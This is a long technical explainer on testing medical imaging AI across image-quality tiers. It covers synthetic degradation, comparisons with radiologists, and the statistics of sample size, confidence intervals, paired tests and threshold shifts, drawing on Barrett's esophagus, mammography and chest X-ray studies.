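The three faults lowered accuracy by about the same amount. But blur caused 100 extra false alarms and almost no extra misses, while contrast enhancement made the AI miss nearly half the fractures. A hospital might switch on contrast enhancement to help its doctors without knowing that it affects the AI.

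### Calibrating the levels

Level 3 blur and level 3 noise may not be equally severe, because the software's developers chose the steps for each fault separately. In the scaphoid study, accuracy was 81% at the third level of blur and 87% at the third level of grayscale noise. This difference may only reflect larger blur steps, so it doesn't establish that the AI handles noise better than blur.

Matching the levels on PSNR, the pixel-by-pixel measure of closeness to the clean image, does not solve this. At a PSNR of about 42 decibels, accuracy was 84% with blur and 89% with noise. The scaphoid study reports a strong linear relationship between PSNR and accuracy, but only after pooling images with different faults and leaving out contrast enhancement, which fitted the pattern badly.

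A better approach is to ask experts how much degradation they would accept. In *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation* (2021), Boita, van Engen and colleagues showed 15 breast radiologists 45 mammograms, each degraded in five ways at six levels. The radiologists chose the worst version they still considered acceptable, on a scale from 1 (the original) to 7 (the most degraded).

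| Fault | Median limit, calcifications | Median limit, soft tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Higher contrast | 1.5 | 2 |
| Lower contrast | 2 | 2 |
| Correlated noise (grain in clumps) | 3 | 3 |
| Quantum noise (too few X-rays) | 3 | 4 |
| Lower resolution | 3.5 | 5 |

An image at step 3 was thus beyond the typical limit for contrast but not for resolution. The limits also depended on the type of lesion, so a tester may need separate levels for calcifications and tumors. Because the radiologists knew where each lesion was and were judging their own confidence, their limits do not show at what point they would start to miss cancers.

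Radiation dose provides an objective scale for degrading X-ray images. A lower dose means fewer X-rays, which raises the noise-to-signal ratio in proportion to 1 ÷ √dose, so a quarter of the dose roughly doubles the ratio. In *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025) X-rayed a model of a human chest at 15 exposure settings and measured the noise in areas of different brightness. They used these measurements to add noise to patients' chest X-rays, simulating doses 50% or 75% lower.

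The average change in AUC for seven chest conditions was 0.005 or less, and the largest was 0.014. However, the AI models worked on images of at most 254 × 305 pixels, and shrinking the X-rays to that size made the noise less prominent, so a system that reads larger images could be affected more. Software should therefore add sensor noise before the AI shrinks the image.

Erenstein and colleagues' results also show why testers should check a simulation against real exposures. At half the dose, the real images of the chest model had a PSNR of 53.1 decibels, compared with 55.7 for the simulated patient images. At a quarter of the dose, the figures were 50.0 and 46.1. The simulation was therefore probably too mild at half the dose and too harsh at a quarter.

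Instead of simulating degradation, testers can image a physical model at different doses. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) took five images of an artificial breast containing a tumor-like mass at each exposure setting, and used a commercial AI system that scores suspicious areas from 1 to 100. At the usual clinical exposure, the scores for the mass ranged from 33 to 56, with a mean of 42. At about half that exposure, they ranged from 36 to 63, with a mean of 51. With only one image per setting, a tester could have seen the score fall from 56 to 36 or rise from 33 to 63. Scores can also vary this way with simulated noise, so testers should make several copies at each noise level with different random numbers.

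The third approach, calibration against real images, shows how often each level occurs. Highton and colleagues combine the results across levels as

degradation = sum of w × (clean result − degraded result) ÷ sum of w,

where w is the weight of each level. An earlier MRI benchmark had fixed the weights in advance, so that the worst of five levels still counted for 8% of the score. Highton and colleagues instead measured the noise in a public collection of lung CT scans and set the weights by how common each level was. The mildest of their seven levels then counted for about 82% of the score, and the four worst for nothing, because such noisy scans hardly ever occurred. A hospital with an old scanner would need to measure its own.

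### AI and radiologists on degraded mammograms

AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) covers a conference talk on one of the few direct comparisons of AI and human readers. Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center took 80 screening mammograms (40 with cancer, 20 with benign findings and 20 normal) and simulated the same five kinds of fault as Boita and colleagues. They based the levels of quality on what radiologists accept. One level was the lowest acceptable quality, and another was realistic but unacceptable. Thirteen breast radiologists and two commercial AI systems scored the images.

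| AUC | Radiologists | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference quality | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Lowest acceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Unacceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The radiologists did just as well on images they would have rejected, so the faults had not removed the information needed for the diagnosis. The AUC of both AI systems fell even at the level of degradation radiologists accept, so a clinic's ordinary quality checks might not catch images on which the AI performs worse.

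Although system B was more sensitive to image quality than the radiologists, it was still much more accurate than they were on the worst images. Its decisions about whether to recall a woman for more tests were also fairly stable. It made the same decision on 78% of the unacceptable images as on the reference ones, which was not significantly different from the radiologists' 82%. System A made the same decision on 68%, which was significantly lower.

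The test was small, and the team plans to repeat it on a larger data set. The reported AUCs also combine all five faults, so readers cannot tell whether noise, contrast or resolution lowered performance. Reporting results for each fault separately would make better use of the design.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested these models on MRI, X-ray and OCT images with weak and strong artifacts (OCT scans show the layers of the retina in cross-section). If a weak artifact leaves the disease visible, the model should give the same diagnosis as for the clean image. If a strong artifact hides the disease, the best answer is that the image is unreadable, and a tester who accepts only "disease" or "no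 disease" would mark that answer wrong.

*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives results for MediMeta-C, a benchmark that adds simulated faults to several types of medical image. After tuning on 7% of the training data, one model had an accuracy of 73% on clean cell microscopy images and 45% on degraded ones. With 10% of the data, its accuracy rose to 80% on clean images but fell to 43% on degraded ones. A developer who tested only on clean images would have concluded that the extra data helped. Another version of the model lost less than one percentage point on degraded images, but only because it had little accuracy to lose, with 17% of clean images classified correctly.

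### The same images in 16 processor settings

Synthetic degradation is most convincing when software also causes the real fault. In the August 2025 Barrett's study, Jong and colleagues tested both versions of their system on the settings that Olympus endoscopy processors use to sharpen the picture and adjust its contrast. The processors offer two types of enhancement, each with eight strengths. The team's software can reproduce all 16 settings exactly, so they rendered the 396 high-quality frames from their matched triplets in each one.

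The table gives the median result across the settings, with the range that covers the middle half of them in parentheses.

| | CADe 1.0 | CADe 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.0% (81.4–93.6%) | 90.8% (89.1–92.4%) |
| Specificity | 73.7% (67.5–78.4%) | 85.4% (82.6–86.7%) |
| AUC | 88.6% (88.2–90.5%) | 95.5% (95.3–95.7%) |

Across the middle half of the settings, specificity varied by 11 percentage points for CADe 1.0 and 4 for CADe 2.0. On the 277 frames without neoplasia, this meant between 60 and 90 false alarms for CADe 1.0 and between 37 and 48 for CADe 2.0. The full ranges were wider. Two hospitals with the same endoscopes and equally skilled doctors could therefore get quite different results from CADe 1.0 because a technician had chosen a different setting. AUC hardly changed between settings, so the hospitals could not have used it to detect the problem.

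The developers had trained CADe 2.0 on simulated versions of all these settings, so the test did not measure how it performs on unfamiliar ones. That would normally be a serious weakness, but it matters less here because a clinic with one of these processors can only use settings that were simulated in training.

### What software cannot reproduce

The main objection to synthetic degradation is that it leaves out some of the most important faults. Software can add blur and noise by applying a rule to every pixel, but mucus is harder to simulate because it has thickness, color and shine, and covers only parts of the lining. When the esophagus collapses, its lining folds, and software cannot work out from an image of the fully open esophagus where the lesion would end up. Several of these faults may also occur together in a hurried examination.

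To train CADe 2.0, Jong and colleagues simulated the processor settings but used real video frames for faults such as a partly blurred lens and poor cleaning. This is consistent with the objection, since they used software only where it could copy the fault exactly.

Other studies suggest that results on simulated faults carry over only partly. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on their simulated faults and raised its average AUC on degraded images by 9.2 points. When they tested it only on types of fault it had not trained on, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as from a generic method that varies color, contrast and sharpness. Much of the 9.2-point gain therefore came from learning those particular faults. If a developer trains on the same simulation a tester uses, the AI may look more robust than it will be in a clinic.

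In *DepthPolyp*, Wu, Ou and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real faults in colonoscopy images. Their software adds motion blur, fog, and bright spots that imitate reflections from wet tissue. They used the Dice score to measure how well AI models outlined polyps, from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. The scores of five models trained on clean images fell by 0.10 to 0.22 on simulated faults. They then trained 13 models on degraded images, and all 13 scored lower on real poor-quality frames than on simulated ones. The best model scored 0.68 on the real frames and 0.78 on the simulated ones.

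The real frames came from other patients and hospitals, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. The same five models ranked highest in both tests. This suggests that simulated faults are better for choosing between systems than for predicting how well the chosen one will do.

Supporters can reply that no other design isolates one cause at a known level. A tier of real low-quality images may show that an AI system misses more cancers, but not whether blur or darkness is the cause. It also cannot show how much blur the system tolerates, because real frames seldom differ in blur alone. Adding noise or blur by software also leaves the lesion in the same place, so an expert's outline from the clean image still fits exactly, whereas with matched frames it fits only roughly.

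The method also needs few cases, because every clean image serves as its own comparison. Highton and colleagues used 30 scans for each task. They compared two versions of a network that outlines the liver. The version that first limited the image to a narrow range of brightness did better on clean scans (a Dice score of 0.91 against 0.81) but had a much worse degradation score for noise (0.22 against 0.12). A hospital would not see that step in a commercial product, but could still detect its effect with a few dozen of its own scans. However, a thousand degraded copies of 30 scans still represent only 30 patients, and may include none with an unusual tumor.

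### Combining simulated and real poor images

Most of the testing can use synthetically degraded images when a fault comes from a known physical or digital change. Before a hospital lowers its X-ray dose, compresses its files more heavily or changes a processor setting, it can simulate the change on images it already has and check whether the AI makes more errors. No real images degraded in this way exist yet, so the only alternative is to make the change and wait for mistakes.

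Testers need real images to study the effects of mucus, bleeding, a collapsed esophagus or a badly positioned patient, but simulation can still help explain the results. If an AI system does badly on a low-quality tier, testers can add blur, darkness and noise separately to the high-quality images, at the levels they measure in the low-quality tier. If blur alone causes a similar drop in performance, steadier images or training on blurred ones might help. If none of the simulated faults causes a similar drop, the cause is probably something the simulation doesn't include or a difference between the patients in the two tiers.

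With matched triplets, a tester can also check the simulation directly. The tester blurs the sharp frame until it roughly matches the blur in the real poor frame of the same lesion, then compares the AI's scores on the two. If the scores agree across many patients, the tester can use simulated blur to fill in the levels between the real tiers. If the AI does much worse on the real frames, the simulated results should not be used to estimate how it will perform in a clinic.

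## How many cases each tier needs and how to state the uncertainty

The sensitivity measured in each tier is an estimate that would vary from one sample of patients to another. Its precision depends mainly on how many diseased patients the tier contains, because sensitivity is the share of them that the AI correctly identifies. Healthy patients count toward specificity, which testers can usually estimate more precisely because healthy cases are easier to find.

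A test set can look large and still have very few diseased patients in its low tier. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed papers from a leading 2023 conference and found a median test set of 500 images for classification, which includes deciding whether an image shows disease. If half of those images showed disease and a tenth of that half were low quality, the low tier would have 25 images showing disease.

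When the high tier is already much larger than the low tier, adding patients to it barely reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them. Suppose a system detects 90% of cancers in a high tier of 900 cancer patients and 80% in a low tier of 30. The 10-point difference is uncertain by about ±14 points. Adding another 900 patients to the high tier would leave the uncertainty at about ±14 points, while adding another 30 to the low tier would reduce it to about ±10.

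### A confidence interval for each tier

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a sensitivity, the Wilson interval is a good default. If p is the measured sensitivity, n the number of diseased patients and z = 1.96, then

center = (p + z² ÷ (2n)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ (4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

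and the interval runs from center − margin to center + margin.

In the March 2025 Barrett's study by Jong and colleagues, which gives no confidence intervals, the conventional system's sensitivity on low-quality frames was 47% in 61 patients with neoplasia. Assuming one frame per patient, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 35% to 59%, so the system may miss anywhere from two in five to almost two in three neoplasias in such frames.

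The next table shows the Wilson interval for a measured sensitivity of 80%.

| Diseased patients in the tier | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 25 | 61% to 91% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 75% to 84% |

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that classification typically takes about 250 cases for an interval 10 points wide, which agrees with the last row. They drew thousands of artificial samples based on the results of real AI models and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. With ten cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained it close to 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a common alternative, the percentile bootstrap (explained below). Beyond about 25 cases, the difference was small. The width also depends on the measure. With about 1,000 cases, the interval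 was typically 5 points wide for balanced accuracy (for a yes-or-no diagnosis, the average of sensitivity and specificity) but wider for AUC.

For planning, a simpler formula gives the number of diseased patients needed for a chosen margin of error E:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E².

Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% takes 62 diseased patients for a margin of ±10 points and 246 for ±5. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) divides this number by the disease rate to get the total number of patients. If the tiers are filled from routine images, testers also have to divide by the tier's share of the diseased patients. For example, if 5% of patients have the disease and a tenth of those have low-quality images, the low tier needs about 12,400 enrolled patients to include 62 with the disease. A team that can't enroll that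 many can deliberately collect extra diseased cases with poor images, as long as it doesn't use the enlarged tier to estimate how common such images are.

### Several images from one patient

These formulas assume that each image is a separate piece of evidence. Ten frames of one tumor provide less information than single frames of ten tumors, because a system that misses a flat, pale lesion in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The usual correction is the design effect:

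design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number = number of images ÷ design effect.

Here m is the average number of images per patient, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results from one patient are. If ρ is 0, a miss in one image doesn't change the chance of a miss in the patient's other images, and the effective number is the total number of images. If ρ is 1, the system detects a patient's lesion in all the images or in none, and the effective number is the number of patients.

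Each tier of the August 2025 Barrett's study had 119 neoplastic frames from 48 patients, so m is about 2.5. Jong and colleagues define sensitivity as a share of patients, but their figures fit only a count of frames (78.2% is 93 of 119), and their Wilson intervals treat those frames as independent. The paper does not report ρ, but if it were 0.5, the design effect would be 1.74 and the effective number about 68. The interval for CADe 2.0's sensitivity of 78% in the low tier would then widen from 70–85% to about 67–86%. The formula assumes that every patient contributes the same number of frames, and uneven numbers would widen the interval further.

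A team that doesn't know ρ can try a range of values, as *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* does for hospital records that may include repeat admissions but lack the patient identifiers needed to measure clustering. The intervals in *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* treat every image as independent because nobody had recorded which images came from the same patient. Testers can avoid this problem by storing an anonymous patient code with every image.

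With patient codes, testers don't need to guess ρ. They can use a bootstrap by patient, which imitates drawing new samples:

1. From the 48 patients with neoplasia, draw 48 at random, putting each one back after the draw. Some patients will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all the frames of each drawn patient, from every tier. Count a patient drawn twice as two patients.
3. Calculate the sensitivity in each tier and the differences between tiers.
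4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

For specificity, testers do the same with the healthy patients, and for AUC they draw from both groups. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* applies this method to dental X-rays, with 5,000 repetitions. The method is called a percentile bootstrap because it takes the middle 95% of the results. André and colleagues found it the most robust method across the settings they tried, though they did not study repeated images.

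The bootstrap is unreliable when a tier is very small or the system makes no mistakes. If the system detects all 20 cancers in a tier, every repetition gives 100%, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%, which reflects the uncertainty much better.

### The same patients or different patients

To plan a comparison between tiers, testers choose the smallest drop in performance they want to detect and the power, which is the chance of getting a statistically significant result if the true drop is that size. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no true difference.

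If each tier has different patients, with sensitivities p₁ and p₂ that average p̄, 80% power takes

n per tier = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, each tier needs about 199 diseased patients, or 398 for two tiers.

If the same patients appear in both tiers, the number depends on how often the system's results disagree within a patient. Call the share of patients with different results D and the drop in sensitivity d. Then

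n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² ÷ d².

If the system detects the disease only in the high-quality image in 14% of patients and only in the low-quality image in 4%, D is 18%, d is 10%, and the test needs about 139 diseased patients in all.

D, the share of patients whose disease the system detects in only one of the two images, is hard to know in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it, which are 10% and 26% for sensitivities of 90% and 80%. At the lower limit, every patient the system misses in the good image is also missed in the poor one, and the test needs about 76 patients. At the upper limit, misses in the two images are unrelated, and the test needs about 202. Even then, pairing halves the number of patients, because each one is used in both tiers. Monti and colleagues give a similar example for two ways of reading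 the same X-rays, with 438 patients in a paired design and 435 per group in an unpaired one. A small pilot can estimate D. Since mislabeling shrinks the measured gap between tiers, testers should also plan to detect a smaller drop than the one they consider important.

Paired results need a paired test. The usual one for sensitivity is McNemar's test, shown here with 150 imaginary cancer patients.

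| | Detected in low-quality image | Missed in low-quality image |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in high-quality image | 114 | 21 |
| Missed in high-quality image | 6 | 9 |

Sensitivity is 90% in the high tier (135 of 150) and 80% in the low tier (120 of 150). The 114 patients detected in both images and the 9 missed in both do not help to show which tier is worse, so the test uses only the other 27. If quality made no difference, those patients should split about evenly. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

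(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (21 − 6)² ÷ (21 + 6) = 8.3,

which gives a p-value of about 0.004.

When few patients have different results, the p-value can depend on which version of the McNemar test you use. In an example from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a transplant. The ordinary version, which uses the formula above, gave p = 0.034, while the exact version gave p = 0.070. The paper recommends the ordinary version or the mid-p version, because the exact version too often misses real differences.

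McNemar's test also assumes one pair per patient. Jong and colleagues used it in the August study to compare CADe 1.0 with CADe 2.0 on frames, and found p = 0.002 for sensitivity in the low tier. If the design effect of 1.74 applied to this comparison too, the p-value would be about 0.02. An adjusted test avoids the guess. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes one by Durkalski and colleagues. Applied to tiers, it starts by counting, for each patient, the pairs of frames in which the system detected the disease only in the high-quality frame. The tester subtracts the pairs with the opposite result and divides by the patient's number of pairs. With x as the result for one patient, the statistic is

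(sum of x)² ÷ sum of x².

A patient with ten pairs then has no more influence than a patient with one.

### What a test across five training folds measures

The p-values in the March study come from a different kind of test. For each of a system's five versions, Jong and colleagues left out a different fifth of the training data, known as a fold. They ran all five on the same 117 test patients. To compare two tiers, they took the difference for each version and used a paired t-test:

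t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the five differences ÷ √5).

This formula includes only the variation between versions of the system, so the test addresses whether a retrained system would show a similar drop on the same 117 patients, not whether the drop would appear in other patients.

A small example shows how different those questions can be. Suppose a test set has only ten cancer patients. All five versions detect nine of them in the high tier. In the low tier, four versions detect eight and the fifth detects seven. The differences are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 points, which gives t = 6 and p = 0.004. The p-value is this low even though each difference amounts to only one or two patients.

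The choice of test probably makes little difference for the conventional system's large drops in sensitivity, from 85% in the high tier to 62% in the moderate tier and 47% in the low tier (p = 0.002 for both drops). The paper doesn't report how many patients had different results in different tiers. In the least favorable case, no patient was missed in both of the tiers being compared. Even then, if we treat the averages as one system's results, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.01 for the moderate tier and 0.0003 for the low tier.

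The drop in AUC from 83% to 80% is much less certain, although its p-value was even smaller (0.0007). By a standard approximation, an AUC of 83% from 61 diseased and 56 healthy patients has a margin of about ±7 points. Pairing makes the difference between two AUCs more precise than either AUC alone, but a 3-point drop would be significant only if the two AUCs rose and fell almost perfectly together from one sample of patients to the next.

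The five versions are not fully independent either, because any two of them share three quarters of their training data. Zeng, Li and colleagues studied a related problem, in which each version is tested on the fold of patients left out of its training, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026). Of 210 studies in leading journals that compared models this way, 97% used tests that ignored the dependence between folds. In simulations with ten folds, such tests found a difference between equally good models about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times, the rate rose to 77%.

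Ignoring overlap in the data can make a p-value much too small. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), based on 50 differences between two models, the ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.000055, and a correction for overlapping data raises it to 0.091. These figures do not apply to the March study, where all versions shared one fixed test set. The correction would not fix the problem there, because it was designed for test patients who change from fold to fold.

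Variation from retraining matters for some questions. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) argues that researchers should count the uncertainty from both the training set and the test set, because a method that works only with one lucky training set is of little use. This applies to the March study's general claim that training on clean images leaves a system weak on poor ones. A hospital that buys a finished product gets one fixed version, so it mainly needs to know how the results would vary between patients. Researchers who train several versions can report both kinds of uncertainty by resampling patients to calculate the interval and listing each version's result separately.

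### Whether one system loses less than another

Testing each system's drop separately and comparing the p-values can make similar drops look different. Suppose system A loses 12 points between the high and low tiers (p = 0.04) and system B loses 10 points (p = 0.08). A report might conclude that A is sensitive to image quality and B is robust, even though their losses differ by only 2 points.

The right test is for an interaction, which here means that the effect of image quality differs between the systems. Testers calculate

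extra loss = (A's high − A's low) − (B's high − B's low)

and put a confidence interval around that single number. With a bootstrap by patient, they calculate the extra loss in every repetition, using the same drawn patients for both systems and both tiers. If the middle 95% of the results lies above zero, A loses more than B.

In the August study, Jong and colleagues compared the sensitivity of CADe 1.0 and CADe 2.0 separately in each tier (p > 0.99 in the high tier and p = 0.002 in the low tier). They write that the gap between the systems widened as quality fell, but they do not report a test of that widening. CADe 1.0 lost 31.9 points and CADe 2.0 lost 15.9, a difference of 16 points. If the four results at each position in the esophagus were unrelated, the interval for that difference would run from about 3 to 29 points with 119 independent frames, and from −1 to 33 with an effective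 number of 68. Matching probably makes the true interval narrower than either. The widening is likely to be real, but the team would have to run the bootstrap on its own data to confirm it.

The March study tested this kind of difference and found that the robust system lost significantly less AUC than the conventional one in both lower tiers (p = 0.004 and p = 0.01). This is the right comparison, but Jong and colleagues made it across the five folds, so these p-values also leave out the variation between patients.

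Detecting an interaction, where one system loses more than the other on poorer images, takes more patients than detecting a drop in one system. If the two systems' losses are unrelated, detecting an extra loss of 10 points takes roughly twice as many patients as detecting a 10-point drop in one system. Whether one system loses more can also depend on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as the relative increase in misses. A system that falls from 95% to 85% and one that falls from 70% to 60% both lose 10 points, but the first system's misses triple while the second's rise by a third. Testers should choose the scale beforehand. Percentage points are usually easier for a clinic to use because they translate directly into missed cancers.

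### Many tiers and many measures

Comparing two systems on three measures (sensitivity, specificity and AUC) in each of three tiers takes nine tests. If the systems were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be 37%.

The Holm–Bonferroni method keeps this chance below 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 9, the second with 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the August study, Jong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, because they had planned all the comparisons and used separate test sets for separate purposes. But the three quality tiers served one purpose and came from the same patients. Five differences across the tiers had a p-value below 0.05, and four remain significant after the correction: specificity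 in all three tiers and sensitivity in the low tier. The moderate-tier difference in AUC (p = 0.02) does not. With a clustering-adjusted p-value of about 0.02, the low-tier difference in sensitivity would also lose significance.

Subdividing the tiers quickly reduces the number of cases in each group. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that 75% of its groups based on one attribute were large enough for adequate power, compared with 31% of those combining two attributes and none of those combining three. Even with 50,000 women, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had fewer than 300 cancers in 25 of its 29 subgroups.

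The best protection is to choose one main comparison before running the AI, such as the drop in sensitivity from the high to the low tier at the clinic's operating threshold. The plan should also fix the tier boundaries, the statistical test and the smallest group for which the team will report a result. *meval* has a setting for this minimum size. Testers can still publish the other comparisons, with intervals, if they label them exploratory.

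### Why a non-significant drop does not show robustness

Suppose 40 cancer patients have images in both tiers, and the system detects 36 of the cancers in the high tier and 32 in the low tier. It detects six cancers only in the high-quality image and two only in the low-quality one. McNemar's test gives p = 0.16, so the 10-point drop in sensitivity is not statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the system may be unaffected by poor quality, or it may miss about an extra quarter of the cancers. A team that wanted its product to look robust could get a non-significant result by testing few patients.

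To show robustness, testers need to set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they would accept, and show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. Warren and colleagues used a margin of 5 percentage points to compare standard breast screening by two human readers with screening in which AI replaced the second reader. Sensitivity with AI was 1.2 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. The largest loss in that interval, 0.7 points, was well below the margin, so sensitivity with AI was non-inferior.

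Among the 35 women with cancer whose mammograms came from Siemens machines, sensitivity with AI was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference of two cancers. The interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference. These data can't establish either that AI does worse on Siemens images or that it does well enough on them.

For matched images, the number of diseased patients needed for 80% power is

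n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) ÷ (margin − d)²,

where d is now the true loss. If 10% of patients have different results in the two tiers and there is no true loss, a margin of 5 points takes about 314 patients and a margin of 10 points about 79. If the system really loses 2 points, the 5-point margin takes about 870. Proving that a system is robust can therefore take many more patients than finding a large weakness.

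The margin should depend on how many extra missed cancers doctors and patients would tolerate, not on how many cases are available. With a 5-point margin, a system could pass while missing up to one more cancer in 20 on low-quality images. A 20-point margin would be easy to meet with a small test set, but CADe 2.0's measured loss of 16 points would fall within it.

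## Reading a difference between tiers

When an AI system misses more disease in the low tier than in the high one, the remedy depends on the cause. The system may be worse at telling diseased images from healthy ones, or its scores may have fallen below a threshold that suited better images. One kind of fault, such as mucus on the lining, may account for most of the errors, and in some images nobody could have seen the disease.

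### Lost information or a shifted threshold

In the March 2025 Barrett's study by Jong and colleagues, the conventional system's sensitivity fell from 85% in the high tier to 47% in the low tier, while its specificity rose from 67% to 83%. The system therefore called a smaller share of frames positive in the low tier, whether or not they showed neoplasia. This suggests a threshold shift, in which scores generally fall while the threshold stays the same. If poor frames had only made neoplasia harder to distinguish from healthy lining, we would not expect specificity to rise.

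Jong and colleagues suggest that the system may have treated blurred or dark images as healthy because it had not trained on such images, and blur and darkness are not signs of neoplasia. Their robust system had trained on blurred and dark images with and without neoplasia, and its specificity fell slightly in the low tier.

A threshold shift is easier to fix than a loss of information. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for patient groups in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. If a model ranks one group's images less well, the developer needs a better model, but if only the error rates differ, a new threshold may be enough. They tested 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. No model had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the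 other. At the first hospital, an AUC difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, so the tests may have missed smaller differences in ranking.

For the conventional Barrett's system, AUC fell from 83% to 71%, so a threshold shift can't be the whole explanation. A simple model from signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. It assumes that the scores of healthy and diseased images follow two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime):

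d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the conventional system,

high tier: d′ = 1.036 + 0.440 = 1.476

low tier: d′ = −0.075 + 0.954 = 0.879.

The two curves are therefore closer together in the low tier, and this narrowing is the loss of information. The second number in each sum is how far the threshold lies above the center of the healthy scores, and its rise from 0.440 to 0.954 is the threshold shift.

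If the tester lowers the threshold for the low tier until specificity is back at 67%, the threshold will be 0.440 above the center of the healthy scores and 0.439 below the center of the diseased scores. About 67% of the neoplastic frames would then score above it, recovering about 20 of the 38 points of lost sensitivity. Among the study's 117 patients, the model would detect about 12 more neoplasias and raise 9 more false alarms. Restoring the full 85% sensitivity would lower specificity to about 44%.

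The same calculation works for the other Barrett's systems. In this model d′ also equals √2 × z(AUC), so the low-tier AUC gives a second estimate. The table shows what low-tier sensitivity would be if low-tier specificity matched high-tier specificity.

| System | Specificity to match | Low-tier sensitivity, measured | After the reset, from sensitivity and specificity | After the reset, from AUC |
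|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 67% | 47% | 67% | 63% |
| Robust | 81% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| CADe 1.0 | 67% | 61% | 72% | 70% |
| CADe 2.0 | 82% | 78% | 86% | 79% |

A new threshold would recover only about a third of the 32 points that CADe 1.0 lost. It would recover nothing for the robust system, because that system's sensitivity and specificity both fell. For CADe 2.0, one estimate implies that about half of the loss is recoverable, while the other implies that almost none is.

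That disagreement is a reason to doubt the bell-curve model. The curves may not have the same width, for example if blur hides flat lesions completely but leaves large ones easy to see. The March figures are also averages over five versions of each system. With so few patients, the 95% margin for the conventional system's low-tier d′ is about ±0.5, so its sensitivity after the reset could be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. A tester who has the individual scores can avoid the bell curves by finding the threshold that 67% of the healthy low-tier frames score below and counting the neoplastic frames above it, though the result would still have sampling error.

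### Using a different threshold for poor images

A separate threshold for each tier is useful only if the clinic knows an image's tier when the AI reads it. Raters grade the images in a test set, but software would have to grade them in a clinic. If it graded a sharp frame as poor, the lower threshold could cause a false alarm, and if it graded a poor frame as sharp, the higher threshold could cause the AI to miss a lesion. The quality software from Jong and colleagues grades each frame, so it could in principle be used to set the threshold, but they have not yet tested it during live examinations.

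The new threshold should also come from different patients than the ones used to judge it. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of AI for pneumonia in children, choosing thresholds with the test set's own labels raised balanced accuracy by 8.3 points on average, compared with choosing them on separate validation data. The paper does this only to measure the gap and does not treat it as a legitimate way to set a threshold. The 67% sensitivity calculated above has the same weakness, because it relies on the low tier's own results.

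Even a properly chosen threshold may not suit another collection of images. In *ORDER-DR*, a study of AI for diabetic retinopathy, a threshold that gave 94% sensitivity on one set of retinal photographs gave 43% on another. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* reports a smaller effect, with thresholds set for at least 90% sensitivity in one group of patients giving between 74% and 97% in the others. A clinic would therefore need to check a low-tier threshold from expert centers on its own poor images. That may not be practical, since *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes resetting thresholds as rarely possible when a model moves between institutions.

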